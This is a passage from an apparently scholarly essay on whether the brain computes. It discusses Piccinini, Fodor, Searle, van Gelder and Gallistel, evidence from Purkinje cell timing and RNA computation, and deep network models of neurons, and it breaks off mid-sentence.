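Some physicists think that the universe computes. Konrad Zuse suggested this, and Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram developed similar ideas. On their view, the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. Space and time would then have smallest units, and every basic quantity would have only finitely many possible values.

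If they are right, the difference between exact and approximate simulation disappears at the most basic level. When a computer calculates a body's fall through air in steps of a tenth of a second, it makes errors because, according to ordinary physics, the body moves continuously. If time goes in steps, a computer that uses the same steps and the same rule makes no errors. A universal Turing machine could then exactly reproduce any finite region of the universe, including a brain, if it also received whatever entered the region from outside.

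Such a simulation would be far from feasible. If, for illustration, each cell were one Planck length across, a human brain would occupy more than 10¹⁰¹ cells. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which many physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to break down. Anyone who wanted to simulate a brain would therefore still have to approximate.

Quantum mechanics is hard to reproduce with a classical cellular automaton, and Feynman's concern about this helped motivate quantum computing. Others, including Seth Lloyd, therefore regard the universe as a quantum computer. On this view, a universal quantum computer could match the universe exactly, but a Turing machine might not, because the weights of a qubit vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this view may just restate quantum mechanics in the language of qubits, without predicting anything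 new.

The cellular automaton hypothesis makes a new claim that is testable in principle. So far there is no direct evidence for it, and most current physics assumes continuous quantities. According to the encyclopedia, its supporters may be motivated mainly by a wish for exact computer models. Such models may not be possible, and their convenience is no reason to assume that brains have an exact digital description.

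### Stomachs and storms

If the bold thesis is true, at least in its approximate form, a Turing machine can simulate a brain, but it can also simulate a stomach or a storm. Piccinini calls this a "Pyrrhic victory" for computationalists, because the bold thesis, like limited pancomputationalism, cannot explain what is special about minds. If "the mind is a Turing machine" meant only that a Turing machine could simulate the mind, "the stomach is a Turing machine" would be true in the same sense.

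If the bold thesis could be false, then even the claim that a Turing machine could approximately simulate a brain says something substantive about brains. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis leaves open whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no step-by-step method can calculate. At present we have no good reason to expect that it will. The known ways to produce uncomputable behaviour require ripples smaller than atoms, weights exact to infinitely many digits, or a route around a black hole, and a brain is small, warm and noisy. But these are facts about brains and physics, and future discoveries could change our view of them. The theorems of Church and Turing would still be true if brains did something that no Turing machine could simulate.

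## The difference between modelling a process and explaining it as computation

A laptop can calculate where Mars will be a year from now by applying Newton's law of gravitation to the positions and velocities of the Sun and planets in 8,760 one-hour steps. Mars follows its path because the Sun and the other planets pull on it. It does no arithmetic, and nothing about its motion corresponds to the length of a step.

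Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, distinguishes this kind of modelling from explaining something as a computation. When a computer models another system, its outputs describe that system's behaviour. The laptop prints certain positions because of its arithmetic, but Mars occupies them because of gravity. In a computational explanation, a system behaves as it does because of a computation it performs itself. For example, a calculator shows 88 after someone enters 52 + 36 because it has added the two numbers.

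Piccinini made the distinction while sorting out versions of pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes. He concluded that only the strongest version matters to the philosophy of mind, and that only the most trivial versions are true. It is trivially true that a computer can describe Mars at least roughly, but nobody has a reason to believe the much stronger claim that Mars moves as it does because it computes. A good computer model of a brain therefore leaves open whether the brain itself computes, as a calculator does, or can merely be described by a computation, as Mars can.

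### The same answers by the same steps

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped write an early theorem-proving program called the Logic Theorist, compared mere prediction to watching a magician. We may know that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how it got there. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* quotes their conclusion that such programs explain human problem-solving only to the extent that they use the same processes as people.

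Fodor had drawn a similar distinction in *Psychological Explanation* (1968). He called a machine weakly equivalent to a person if the two behave alike, and strongly equivalent if their behaviour also comes from the same kind of process. Explaining a person's behaviour as computation means claiming that the person is strongly equivalent to some abstract machine.

Suppose two people can both add. Ann starts with the first number and counts up by ones, so for 52 + 9 she counts from 53 to 61. Ben adds the digits in columns from the right and carries when necessary. If Ann needs half a second for each count, and Ben needs a second for each column and half a second to carry, they differ as follows:

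| Sum | Ann's steps and time | Ann's typical errors | Ben's steps and time | Ben's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 + 9 = 61 | 9 counts, 4.5 seconds | 60 or 62 | 2 columns and a carry, 2.5 seconds | 51 |
| 52 + 36 = 88 | 36 counts, 18 seconds | 87 or 89 | 2 columns, 2 seconds | none from carrying |

Ann takes four times as long over 52 + 36 as over 52 + 9, while Ben is slightly quicker on 52 + 36. If Ann slips on one count in a hundred, she makes at least one slip in about 9 percent of her attempts at 52 + 9 and about 30 percent of her attempts at 52 + 36. When Ben forgets to carry, his answer is ten too low. An investigator could distinguish their methods by their times and mistakes, but not by their correct answers alone.

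In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-grade children on simple sums. The average time rose by about 0.4 seconds for each unit in the smaller number, as if the children started with the larger number and counted up. Adults' times rose by only about 0.02 seconds per unit, which is too fast for silent counting. But in 1987 Robert Siegler asked children how they had solved each problem and found that they used several methods. They reported counting up from the larger number in only about a third of cases, although the average times fitted that method well. So a model can fit average times well and still be wrong about how a particular child adds.

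Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes other evidence that can help. Psychologists give people two tasks at once and look for extra errors, which suggest that the tasks use the same process. They also look for patients who have lost one ability and kept another, and for other patients with the opposite loss. Bechtel compares this with how biochemists studied the way cells ferment sugar. They proposed a series of reactions, blocked one enzyme at a time, and checked whether the substance it normally converts built up. They could establish that a step occurred before anyone had isolated the enzyme. Psychologists can likewise have good evidence for a step in someone's reasoning without knowing which neurons carry it out.

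### What counts as a step

A claim of strong equivalence is incomplete until someone specifies how finely to divide the process. To add 52 and 9, Ben first adds 2 and 9. He may remember that the answer is 11, or he may count up to it. If he counts, his method is more like Ann's than it first seemed. Searle describes a computer that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and that does the additions by converting the numbers to binary and rewriting 0s and 1s. The computer multiplies as a child might if we describe only the additions, but not if we also describe the binary steps.

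The psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn tried to define this distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He held that each computing system has a functional architecture, which includes its basic operations, those it can perform without smaller computational steps. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they carry out the same procedure using the same basic operations. One of his tests for strong equivalence is relative time. A laptop may be a billion times faster than Ben, but if it adds by his method, the sums that take him more steps should take it more steps too.

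His other test is whether a person's beliefs and goals can change the process in a way that makes sense given those beliefs. If they can, the process involves reasoning and is not part of the architecture. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, passes the test for architecture because the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

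Pylyshyn applied the test to experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, in which people memorised a map of an island, imagined it, and mentally travelled from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, and Kosslyn inferred that they were scanning something like a picture. Pylyshyn answered that people know longer journeys take more time, and may reproduce this when they imagine a journey. When people used the same imagined map to judge the direction from one place to another, distance made no difference to their times. This does not rule out inner pictures, but it shows that people's reaction times may reflect what they take the task to be. A match in timing is therefore weaker evidence of matching steps for a person than for a calculator, whose timing does not depend on beliefs about the task.

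Marcin Miłkowski remarks in the discussion under his post *Is the mind is a Turing machine?* that requiring a procedure to finish in a reasonable time excludes far more theories than the difference between finite and infinite memory does. In the post, he argues that Fodor's distinction makes sense if a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts carry out the computation. He also suspects that people who argue about whether different systems can realise the same mental process sometimes have different kinds of equivalence in mind. For example, Ann and Ben realise the same process if we mean addition, but not if we mean a particular way of adding.

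A system can perform a series of computational steps without storing instructions for them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had earlier required each step to be caused by an inner representation of a rule. Piccinini (2007) objects in *Computing Mechanisms* that most Turing machines, such as the stroke machine, would then not count as computing, because only universal ones work from a table written on their tape. So evidence that Ben carries digits is not evidence that his brain contains a stored instruction to carry.

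### Rules for any material

Ben's method is a rule about digits, so it works with marks on paper, beads on an abacus, or the positions of cogs, as long as the device can distinguish ten digits and respond to each correctly. Piccinini calls a process medium-independent if its rule doesn't depend on any physical properties of the things it works on except the differences used to tell them apart.

Medium independence is a stricter condition than being possible to make from different materials. A mousetrap can be wood or steel and can use a spring or glue, but it has to catch mice. With an adding machine, we can change the inputs and outputs as well as the parts. Digestion is more like trapping mice, since a stomach has to break down particular chemicals, and a laptop that simulates the process perfectly does not digest any food. Similarly, an engineer could build a circuit whose voltages obey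 the equations of Mars's orbit, but the circuit would not pull on the Earth as Mars does.

Someone who says that thinking is computation therefore makes a risky claim about the brain's chemistry. Alcohol makes people slower and more careless at addition. On a computational account, it interferes with the machine from outside, as heat does with a chip, and is not part of what the rule for adding describes. If we could explain most influences on thinking only by naming particular chemicals, as with alcohol, a medium-independent rule would explain little. The claim also cannot extend to actions such as lifting a cup, which require physical movement as well as symbol processing.

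Computational explanation also has a lower limit. As Piccinini describes it, engineers explain a computer by its processor and memory, those by their registers and circuits, and the circuits by logic gates, the simplest parts that compute. They can explain how a gate works too, but in terms of currents and semiconductors. A gate is useful in an adding machine because these physical details usually don't matter, and a complete physical description of the gate would leave that fact out.

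### Making mistakes

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory predicted, by an amount now put at about 43 seconds of arc per century. Some suspected an undiscovered planet, and Einstein later explained the difference with a new theory of gravity. When a planet's motion differs from a calculation, the error is in the calculation or in the facts and theory behind it, not in the planet's motion.

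Computing systems can themselves be at fault. Piccinini says that a mechanism miscomputes if it is computing a function f, receives the input i, and gives an output other than f(i). Ben miscomputes when he adds 52 and 9, forgets to carry, and gets 51 instead of 61. Engineers put much of their effort into preventing miscomputation, and Piccinini thinks a theory of computing has to make sense of that effort.

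Miscomputing differs from misrepresenting. A painting can misrepresent a duke without computing anything, and a card-sorting machine can put two cards in the wrong order even if the marks on them do not stand for anything.

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described children whose mistakes in subtraction were systematic rather than slips. One common habit is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 52 − 36 comes out as 24 instead of 16. A child who does this may carry out her own procedure perfectly, so she miscomputes only if the function she is computing is subtraction rather than the one her procedure defines. The regularity of her errors is good evidence about her steps, but it doesn't settle which function she is computing. A teacher can settle that, but Kripke's problem remains for the brain processes that aren't learned.

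### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a system can do a job that seems intelligent without computing. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. If the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the flywheel slows, the arms fall and the linkage opens the valve.

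A computational governor could do the same job. In Bechtel's account of van Gelder's contrast, it would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed and how far to move the valve, move the valve, and start again. Watt's governor does not go through these stages, because the arms and the valve move together all the time.

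Van Gelder explained the governor with a differential equation. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, s is the spindle's speed, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction, then

θ″ = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′.

The first term pushes the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third slows their movement. When the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where cos θ = g/(ls²), provided it turns fast enough to lift them. Arms half a metre long hang at 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at 60 degrees at 60 times a minute. A second equation gives the effect of the valve on the engine's speed, and together the two equations show whether the engine settles at a steady speed or keeps speeding up and slowing down.

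Van Gelder also denied that the governor represents anything. He thought the relation between the arms' angle and the flywheel's speed was too subtle to count as representation, because the angle lags behind the speed except when both are steady, and each is always affecting the other. Bechtel disagrees. He counts something as a representation if it stands in for something else in guiding a process that uses it. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form that the valve could use. On Bechtel's account, the lag means only that the arms sometimes misrepresent the speed slightly, and a thing can stand in for something that it also affects.

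Bechtel's reply makes a persuasive case that Watt's governor uses a representation, but it does not show that the governor computes, because the governor still does not go through the calculations in van Gelder's list. If Bechtel is right, finding states in the brain that represent things outside it is not enough to show that the brain computes.

Van Gelder's more ambitious suggestion was that people may resemble the governor. One of the best examples is a task studied by Scott Kelso. Hold out both index fingers and move them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As you speed up, you will suddenly find them moving towards and away from each other instead. Let φ be the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0 in the mirror-image pattern and π in the parallel one. Kelso and his colleagues Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz proposed that

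φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive and b/a falls as the movement gets faster. Near φ = π, a small disturbance grows at the rate a − 4b. It dies away if b/a is more than a quarter and grows if b/a is less, so the parallel pattern suddenly becomes unstable. The mirror-image pattern is stable at every speed.

The equation explains the switch without any step at which the brain decides to change pattern. Researchers often solve such equations on computers, but this is modelling, as it was with Mars. But Bechtel points out that some dynamical models explain a phenomenon only by deriving it from a general law, as one might derive a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume, without identifying the parts responsible. Van Gelder's case is strongest for skills that depend mostly on timing, such as moving one's fingers, and weaker for long division, where people can write down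 the intermediate steps.

### Useful simplifications

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that computational models can explain a lot even if the brain is not literally a computer. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that neuroscientists have to simplify the brain because it is too complicated to understand in full, and that comparing it to a computer is one way to do so. The comparison lets them concentrate on electrical signals and treat a cell's metabolism and growth as details of the hardware. Engineers design computers to keep signalling and hardware details apart, but living cells use much of the same machinery to signal and to stay alive, so researchers may be partly imposing this separation on the brain.

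She had earlier discussed models of what neuroscientists call canonical computations, which occur in many parts of the nervous system. In one of these computations, normalisation, a neuron's response depends on its own input D divided by the total activity N of its neighbours. In a simple version, the response is D/(c + N), where c is a constant. With c = 10, D = 50 and N = 90, the response is 0.5. If the scene becomes twice as intense, so that D = 100 and N = 180, the response rises only to about 0.53. The neuron therefore signals how its input compares with its neighbours' and is hardly affected by the overall level.

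Researchers have found normalisation in the visual systems of mammals and the olfactory system of the fruit fly, apparently produced by different cellular mechanisms. Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that we can explain why normalisation is so common by showing that it codes information efficiently, without describing any of those mechanisms. This explains well why a circuit responds as it does, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the circuit, so it cannot establish strong equivalence with a machine. Calling the model a simplification doesn't settle whether it is true either, because a simplified description can still pick out a real pattern, as Dennett argued.

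Richmond goes further and argues that philosophers do not need a definition of computing to understand why computational explanations succeed. Scientists often borrow methods from another field. Engineers use the equations of fluids to study traffic jams without concluding that traffic is a fluid, and hospital staff have copied Formula 1 pit crews to improve how they hand over patients after surgery. Richmond argues that computer science gave psychologists and neuroscientists the kind of language they wanted for describing how inputs lead to outputs through a series of simpler operations. For example, researchers explain part of colour vision by saying that certain cells in the retina calculate aL − bM, where L and M are the responses of two kinds of light receptor and a and b are weights.

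This weakens a popular argument for computationalism. Colombo lists the fruitfulness of computational models in psychology and neuroscience among the theory's main sources of support. If Richmond is right, those models could be just as fruitful without anything in the brain being a computer.

On Richmond's view, researchers can still investigate most of what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to find out. He wants models of the processes that produce behaviour, and he says that a neuroscientist who matched her model to arbitrary features of the brain "would be laughed out of the lab meeting". A model in which Ben carries digits would be wrong if Ben counted. But Richmond drops the further question of whether carrying digits makes Ben's brain a computer. A psychologist who studies arithmetic may not need an answer to that question, but someone who thinks that having a mind consists in computing does.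 Richmond would also allow a computational explanation of the weather if anyone found one helpful, whereas Piccinini treats the weather as a standard example of something that does not compute.

### Whether physics does all the work

A transistor switches because of the voltage on it, and a neuron fires because charged atoms cross its membrane. If every event in a calculator or a brain has a complete physical cause, a computation seems to have nothing left to cause. Jaegwon Kim and other philosophers have raised the same problem about mental causes in general.

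Fodor gave an answer in his 1974 paper *Special Sciences*, using the example of Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay by handing over a banknote, signing a cheque or exchanging strings of shells. A physicist could describe each of these completely, but the only physical term that covered all payments and nothing else would be an endless list joined by "or". The law connects things that have little in common physically, and we can't state it without the word "payment".

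Mistakes in addition are similar. Ben forgets to carry, a clerk fails to move a bead on an abacus, and a lever breaks in an old adding machine. In each case 52 + 9 comes out as 51. A physical account of the lever explains the adding machine's answer but not Ben's, whereas "it failed to carry" explains all three. It also identifies what made the answers wrong. They would have been the same if the lever had been slightly longer or the clerk's fingers slightly colder, but they would have been right if the carry had taken place.

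Searle denies that such explanations work for the brain. He holds that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the circuits that run it. Turing's clerk is an exception, since he writes what he does partly because he consciously follows rules. With a shop-bought computer, we can mention the programmer's intentions. Searle compares explaining a machine's response by which text editor it is running to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Unconscious brain processes have neither a conscious rule-follower nor a programmer, so in his view a computational pattern in them explains nothing.

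He supports this with the example of a word processor, which simulates an old typewriter better than any program he knew of simulated a brain. Yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing software. The example works well against people who infer a brain's program from its behaviour. But the word processor and the typewriter are only weakly equivalent. Pressing a key produces a letter in both, but the typewriter does it by striking an inked ribbon with a metal arm. A psychologist with evidence that Ben carries digits is in a better position, because her evidence is about what happens between the question and the answer.

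Searle also cites a 1959 study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, which explained how the frog's eye detects insects by describing the frog's nerve cells. He remarks that nobody criticised them for leaving out the frog's program. That seems right, and a computationalist can accept it for any process that we understand well enough in biological terms and find only in one kind of nervous system, because Fodor's argument applies only where the same generalisation holds for physically different things. Bechtel adds that researchers called some of these cells bug detectors partly because of what the frog does when they fire, so the explanation did not rest on anatomy alone.

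Fodor and Searle disagree less on the main point than they seem to. Fodor agreed that every particular mental event is a physical event, so he did not think that a program has causal powers beyond those of the voltages. He could still hold that a computation explains things a list of voltages would not. Searle's strongest reason for rejecting this is his separate claim that computations exist only relative to an observer. Someone who rejects that claim has little reason to treat the explanation "it failed to carry" differently from "the cheque bounced".

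But Fodor's argument protects every science that has its own vocabulary, not only computational psychology, and it applies equally to Kelso's equation. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey asked pairs of people sitting side by side to watch each other and each swing a leg in time with the other's. As they sped up, the pairs tended to switch from alternating their legs to swinging them together, as a single person's fingers do. One person's fingers are connected by nerves, but the two people were connected only by sight, so the generalisation holds for physically different systems, and it does so without referring to computation.

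## Evidence on whether the brain computes with discrete symbols

A brain could obey every law of physics without containing anything like the symbols on a Turing machine's tape. So evidence could count against the claim that the brain contains such symbols, provided we know what to look for.

A brain with a Turing-style architecture should have clearly distinct kinds of physical states that last as long as the memory does, and processes that write these states and later read them. Its stored contents should be able to change without changing those processes, just as a Turing machine's table stays the same whatever is on its tape.

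The standard view of memory in neuroscience is instead that learning strengthens or weakens synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. A changed synapse makes the network respond differently, much as a worn path across a field changes where people walk. A Turing-style brain needs memories that are more like an address in a notebook, which we can copy, compare with another address, or use to work out a distance.

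### What animals have to remember

Gallistel and King, in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), argue that brains must have an addressable memory that other processes can write to and read from. Much of their evidence comes from animal behaviour, such as that of scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that jays that had learned how quickly worms rot looked for hidden worms after 4 hours but for hidden peanuts after 124 hours. The jays seem to remember what they hid, where and when, and to combine these facts with what they know about worms. When a jay hides food, it can't know which facts it will need later or what it will have to work out from them, so Gallistel and King infer that the brain stores the facts in a form that later processes can retrieve.

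They conclude that the standard view of memory cannot be right, a thesis that the linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2012) calls deliberately provocative. Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, accepts that if the standard view is right and memory consists only of lasting changes in synapses, there is no neurobiological evidence for symbols in the brain.

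Piccinini replied in the Brains Blog's *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) that much of the book attacks a straw man. Most cognitive neuroscientists already think that the brain represents things, and he found it far from clear that the mechanisms they study are too weak to explain the behaviour in the book. The jays' behaviour is good evidence that brains store and combine facts. But the case against synapses relies partly on the fact that nobody has found a plausible way for a neural network to provide an addressable memory, which is weak evidence that no such way exists. The behaviour also doesn't show whether the stored facts are discrete.

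*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016) describes some direct evidence of memory outside synapses. In neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, grown in a dish, a long-term memory survived after a drug eliminated the synapses that had formed during learning. Something else in the cells must have preserved the memory, but a lasting change inside a cell is not necessarily a symbol that other processes can read.

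### A duration stored in a single cell

Gallistel's best candidate for a readable memory comes from experiments on blinking. If a tone regularly precedes a puff of air to the eye by, say, 300 milliseconds, an animal learns to blink just before the puff is due, so it must have stored the interval. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that typically fire 40 to 80 times a second. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells pause their firing, and the pause releases the blink.

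Each Purkinje cell receives signals about the tone through some 200,000 parallel fibres and signals about the puff through a single climbing fibre. In the usual explanation, different parallel fibres are active at different times after the tone begins, and learning changes the synapses of the fibres active when the puff arrives. The cell would then only have to respond to a time signal from elsewhere.

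In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014) tested this in ferrets. They replaced the tone with evenly spaced electrical pulses to the parallel fibres, and the puff with pulses to the climbing fibre. The parallel-fibre pulses contained no information about the interval, yet the cells still learned to pause at the right time, even when a drug blocked the neighbouring neurons that inhibit them.

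Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, report that the length of the stimulation hardly affected a trained Purkinje cell's response. After training with an interval of 150 milliseconds, the response was the same whether they gave 8 pulses in 17.5 milliseconds or 81 pulses in 800. This is hard to explain if the cell measures time by letting some chemical build up for as long as the input lasts. When they changed the interval, the old response died out and a new one appeared at the new time, with no gradual shift between them. Some retrained cells responded at both times, which a single adjustable delay could not produce because it can hold only one value at once.

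In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) later analysed the pauses one trial at a time, including those of 22 cells trained by stimulating the parallel fibres. In 14 of these cells, the stimulation continued well past when the climbing-fibre signal was due, so the end of the stimulation could not have determined when the pause ended. Across their experiments, a pause usually began abruptly and consisted of one unusually long gap between spikes (nerve impulses). Its start and end times were almost uncorrelated. Gallistel and colleagues conclude that the cell stores the interval and reads it twice, once to start the pause and once to end it.

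If they are right, training stores a value in the cell and a nerve impulse reads it. But the experiments don't show that any other process can use the value, as a jay might use the age of a cache to decide where to look. They also don't show that the value is discrete. The time at which a pause ended typically varied from trial to trial by about 22 percent of its average. If that proportion held for all intervals from 0.1 to 2 seconds, a single pause could distinguish only about four durations with few mistakes, for example 0.1, 0.24, 0.58 and 1.4 seconds. The stored value may be more exact than any one reading of it, and the brain could average over many cells, but the pauses themselves look more like imprecise measurements of a continuous quantity than like digits.

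Johansson and Hesslow tentatively suggest a mechanism that is partly discrete and partly continuous. They imagine a few types of molecular "timer unit", each with its own delay. Training with an interval between two of these delays would select some units of each type, much as the eye registers a range of colours with three types of cone. The units would be discrete, but the interval would depend on their proportions. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes a mechanism within individual synapses. If something like this is correct, the experiment is evidence against the usual account of synaptic learning, but not against the idea that memories are stored in synapses.

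Attempts to reproduce the effect outside a living animal have had mixed results. In *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026) recorded from 45 Purkinje cells in slices of mouse cerebellum. At room temperature, ten cells that received both kinds of stimulation came to fire less during the parallel-fibre pulses, while six that received only those pulses showed no clear change. But the reduction was not timed to the interval. The recordings may have been too short, since training in live animals usually takes many more trials.

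Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2014 experiment, reviewed 74 animal studies in *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*. Only three of the studies both interfered with Purkinje cells and measured what the cells did. The reviewers found no support for a single mechanism, and they warn that much of the evidence comes from a few specialised laboratories. It is still undecided whether Purkinje cells store the memory or only help to express it. Rival accounts also remain possible. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) lists several, including the older idea that the cells whose axons form the parallel fibres provide the time signal. Goldstein, Brown and Raman (2026), in *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony*, looked for information about duration in the joint activity of hundreds of Purkinje cells in awake mice,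 instead of inside single cells.

### Universal computation in RNA

Gallistel and King's book also inspired a much bolder proposal (The Transmitter, 2024). *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) suggests that living cells contain a universal computer made of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA and use to make proteins, among other things.

He starts from the premise that a universal machine must be able to use more memory during a computation without changing its rules. The usual models of neural networks have a fixed number of variables. People have made such systems universal in theory by storing a whole tape in the digits of one variable, but the slightest error in the equations ruins them. Others have built only part of a Turing machine out of neurons. In 2020, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues made a tape from groups of simulated neurons,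 but something outside the network had to act as the scanner. A strand of RNA, by contrast, can grow longer, and it is already a string of symbols from an alphabet of four.

An enzyme that worked like Turing's scanner would have to be implausibly complicated, so Akhlaghpour uses combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s that can compute whatever Turing machines can. It has no scanner or states, only strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them. Four rules are enough:

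| Rule | Effect | Evidence that cells can do this to RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Kxy → x | deletes y | cells routinely cut out stretches of RNA |
| Cxyz → xzy | swaps y and z | several studies have found reordered segments |
| Wxy → xyy | copies y | a cell's own enzymes copy the RNA of some viruses |
| Bxyz → x(yz) | puts y and z in brackets | nobody has documented the necessary insertion |

For example, CKab becomes Kba by the rule for C, and Kba becomes b by the rule for K. In a cell, a different enzyme could apply each rule whenever the right sequence occurred, without any central control.

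Brackets are difficult to handle because an enzyme deleting a bracketed expression must find the matching bracket, however many others lie between. Akhlaghpour represents each pair of brackets by two complementary sequences. RNA folds so that these sequences stick together and everything between them forms a loop. An enzyme could then remove the whole expression by cutting at the base of the loop, without counting brackets.

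He proves that editing rules of this kind can compute everything a Turing machine can, given enough RNA. He also gives a version that needs only cutting, joining, and a steady supply of strands transcribed from DNA, without copying RNA or inserting brackets. The existence of the enzymes is a conjecture, and so is the claim that thinking depends on them.

Computing with RNA faces considerable obstacles. An estimated 20 to 50 percent of messenger RNAs can fold in more than one way, which would put the brackets in the wrong places. RNA molecules have an average half-life of about seven hours, so lasting memories would have to be written back into DNA. Speed may be the worst problem. In Akhlaghpour's models, adding two numbers takes on the order of 10,000 cuts and joins. The spliceosome, the cell's main machinery for cutting out stretches of RNA, needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join.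 At that rate, 10,000 operations in a row would take about 28 hours. Many could happen at the same time, but people add small numbers in a second or two.

The theory is testable. It implies that cells edit some RNA until it differs radically from the DNA it came from, and that this editing affects behaviour or development. Researchers could start by examining the sequences they normally discard because they match nothing in the genome. The theory would be false if replacing most non-coding DNA with random sequences left thinking and development intact. The proposed enzymes remain hypothetical. Akhlaghpour's proof makes it harder to say that biology could not build a universal machine, but his main reason for thinking it has built one is that such a machine would be useful and fairly easy to evolve.

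### Signals between neurons

Piccinini thinks looking for digits in the brain is generally a mistake. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), he and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that digital computation requires strings of digits, that analogue computation requires continuous signals, and that typical signals between neurons are neither continuous nor strings of digits.

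A digit has to belong to one of a few types and have a definite place in a string, since 52 and 25 are different numbers. A neuron's spikes are much alike, and what usually matters is their rate and timing. McCulloch and Pitts could treat spikes as digits because all the neurons in their nets updated at the same time, so each neuron had a 0 or a 1 at every step. Without a shared clock, we would have to choose the steps ourselves. If we divide a second into five-millisecond slots and write 1 for each slot with a spike, starting the slots two milliseconds later may give a different string for the same spikes.

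The number of spikes per second can vary by degrees, like a continuous signal, but each spike is a separate event. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a third kind, neither digital nor analogue, which needs its own mathematics. In comments on the Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini adds that the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of spikes. Whether it counts as analogue depends partly on definitions. If analogue computation meant only using larger quantities to represent larger quantities, a firing rate could be analogue even though the spikes are separate.

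The argument is strong against the old idea that a spike is a 1 and its absence a 0, but weaker against the idea that the brain uses digits in some other form. Noise margins let a computer treat continuous voltages as digits, and groups of neurons might similarly have a few stable patterns of activity that serve as digits, even if no single spike does. Molecules inside neurons might also store digits, as Gallistel and Akhlaghpour suspect. To support either suggestion, researchers would have to find the patterns or molecules and show that other processes read them.

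In a later Brains Blog post, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini writes that he knows of no refutation of his argument, and that informed writers more or less agree that neural computation is not, in general, digital. He is not a neutral judge of his own argument, but the Purkinje and RNA research is still unsettled, so it gives his opponents little evidence against it.

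### A deep network for one neuron

Some impressive recent models of neurons and brains tell us less about whether the brain computes with discrete symbols than they might seem to. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained a deep network, which passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. The network learned to predict the simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond from the times at which signals reached its synapses.

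According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023), the network had seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable numbers, but it did almost as well with four layers. The study's own four-layer version had more adjustable numbers, 31 million, mainly because it divided time more finely. It ignored the shape of the cell's branches and treated all 2,200 synapses as if they could interact directly.

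Nothing in the cell corresponds to the network's layers, and the cell can't be identical with every network that fits it. The match is evidence only that the network is weakly equivalent to a simulated neuron over the inputs tested. The number of layers is more useful as a measure of how complicated the cell's responses are. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to match it. So one neuron may do far more than the single "and" or "or" that McCulloch and Pitts attributed to it.

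In 2025, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reported that networks trained to recognise human speech could help predict how neurons in squirrel monkeys respond to sound. For some recording sites, the networks' features accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain. The match is more surprising because the networks were not trained to imitate the monkeys' neurons. It suggests that the networks and the monkeys pick out similar features of sounds, but not that they do so by the same steps or perform the same task, since squirrel monkeys do not transcribe speech.

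### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

A deep network has millions of numbers that training can adjust to fit the data. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, adjusted only one. They took a map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple rule. If v is a neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is its current input, and time is in milliseconds, then

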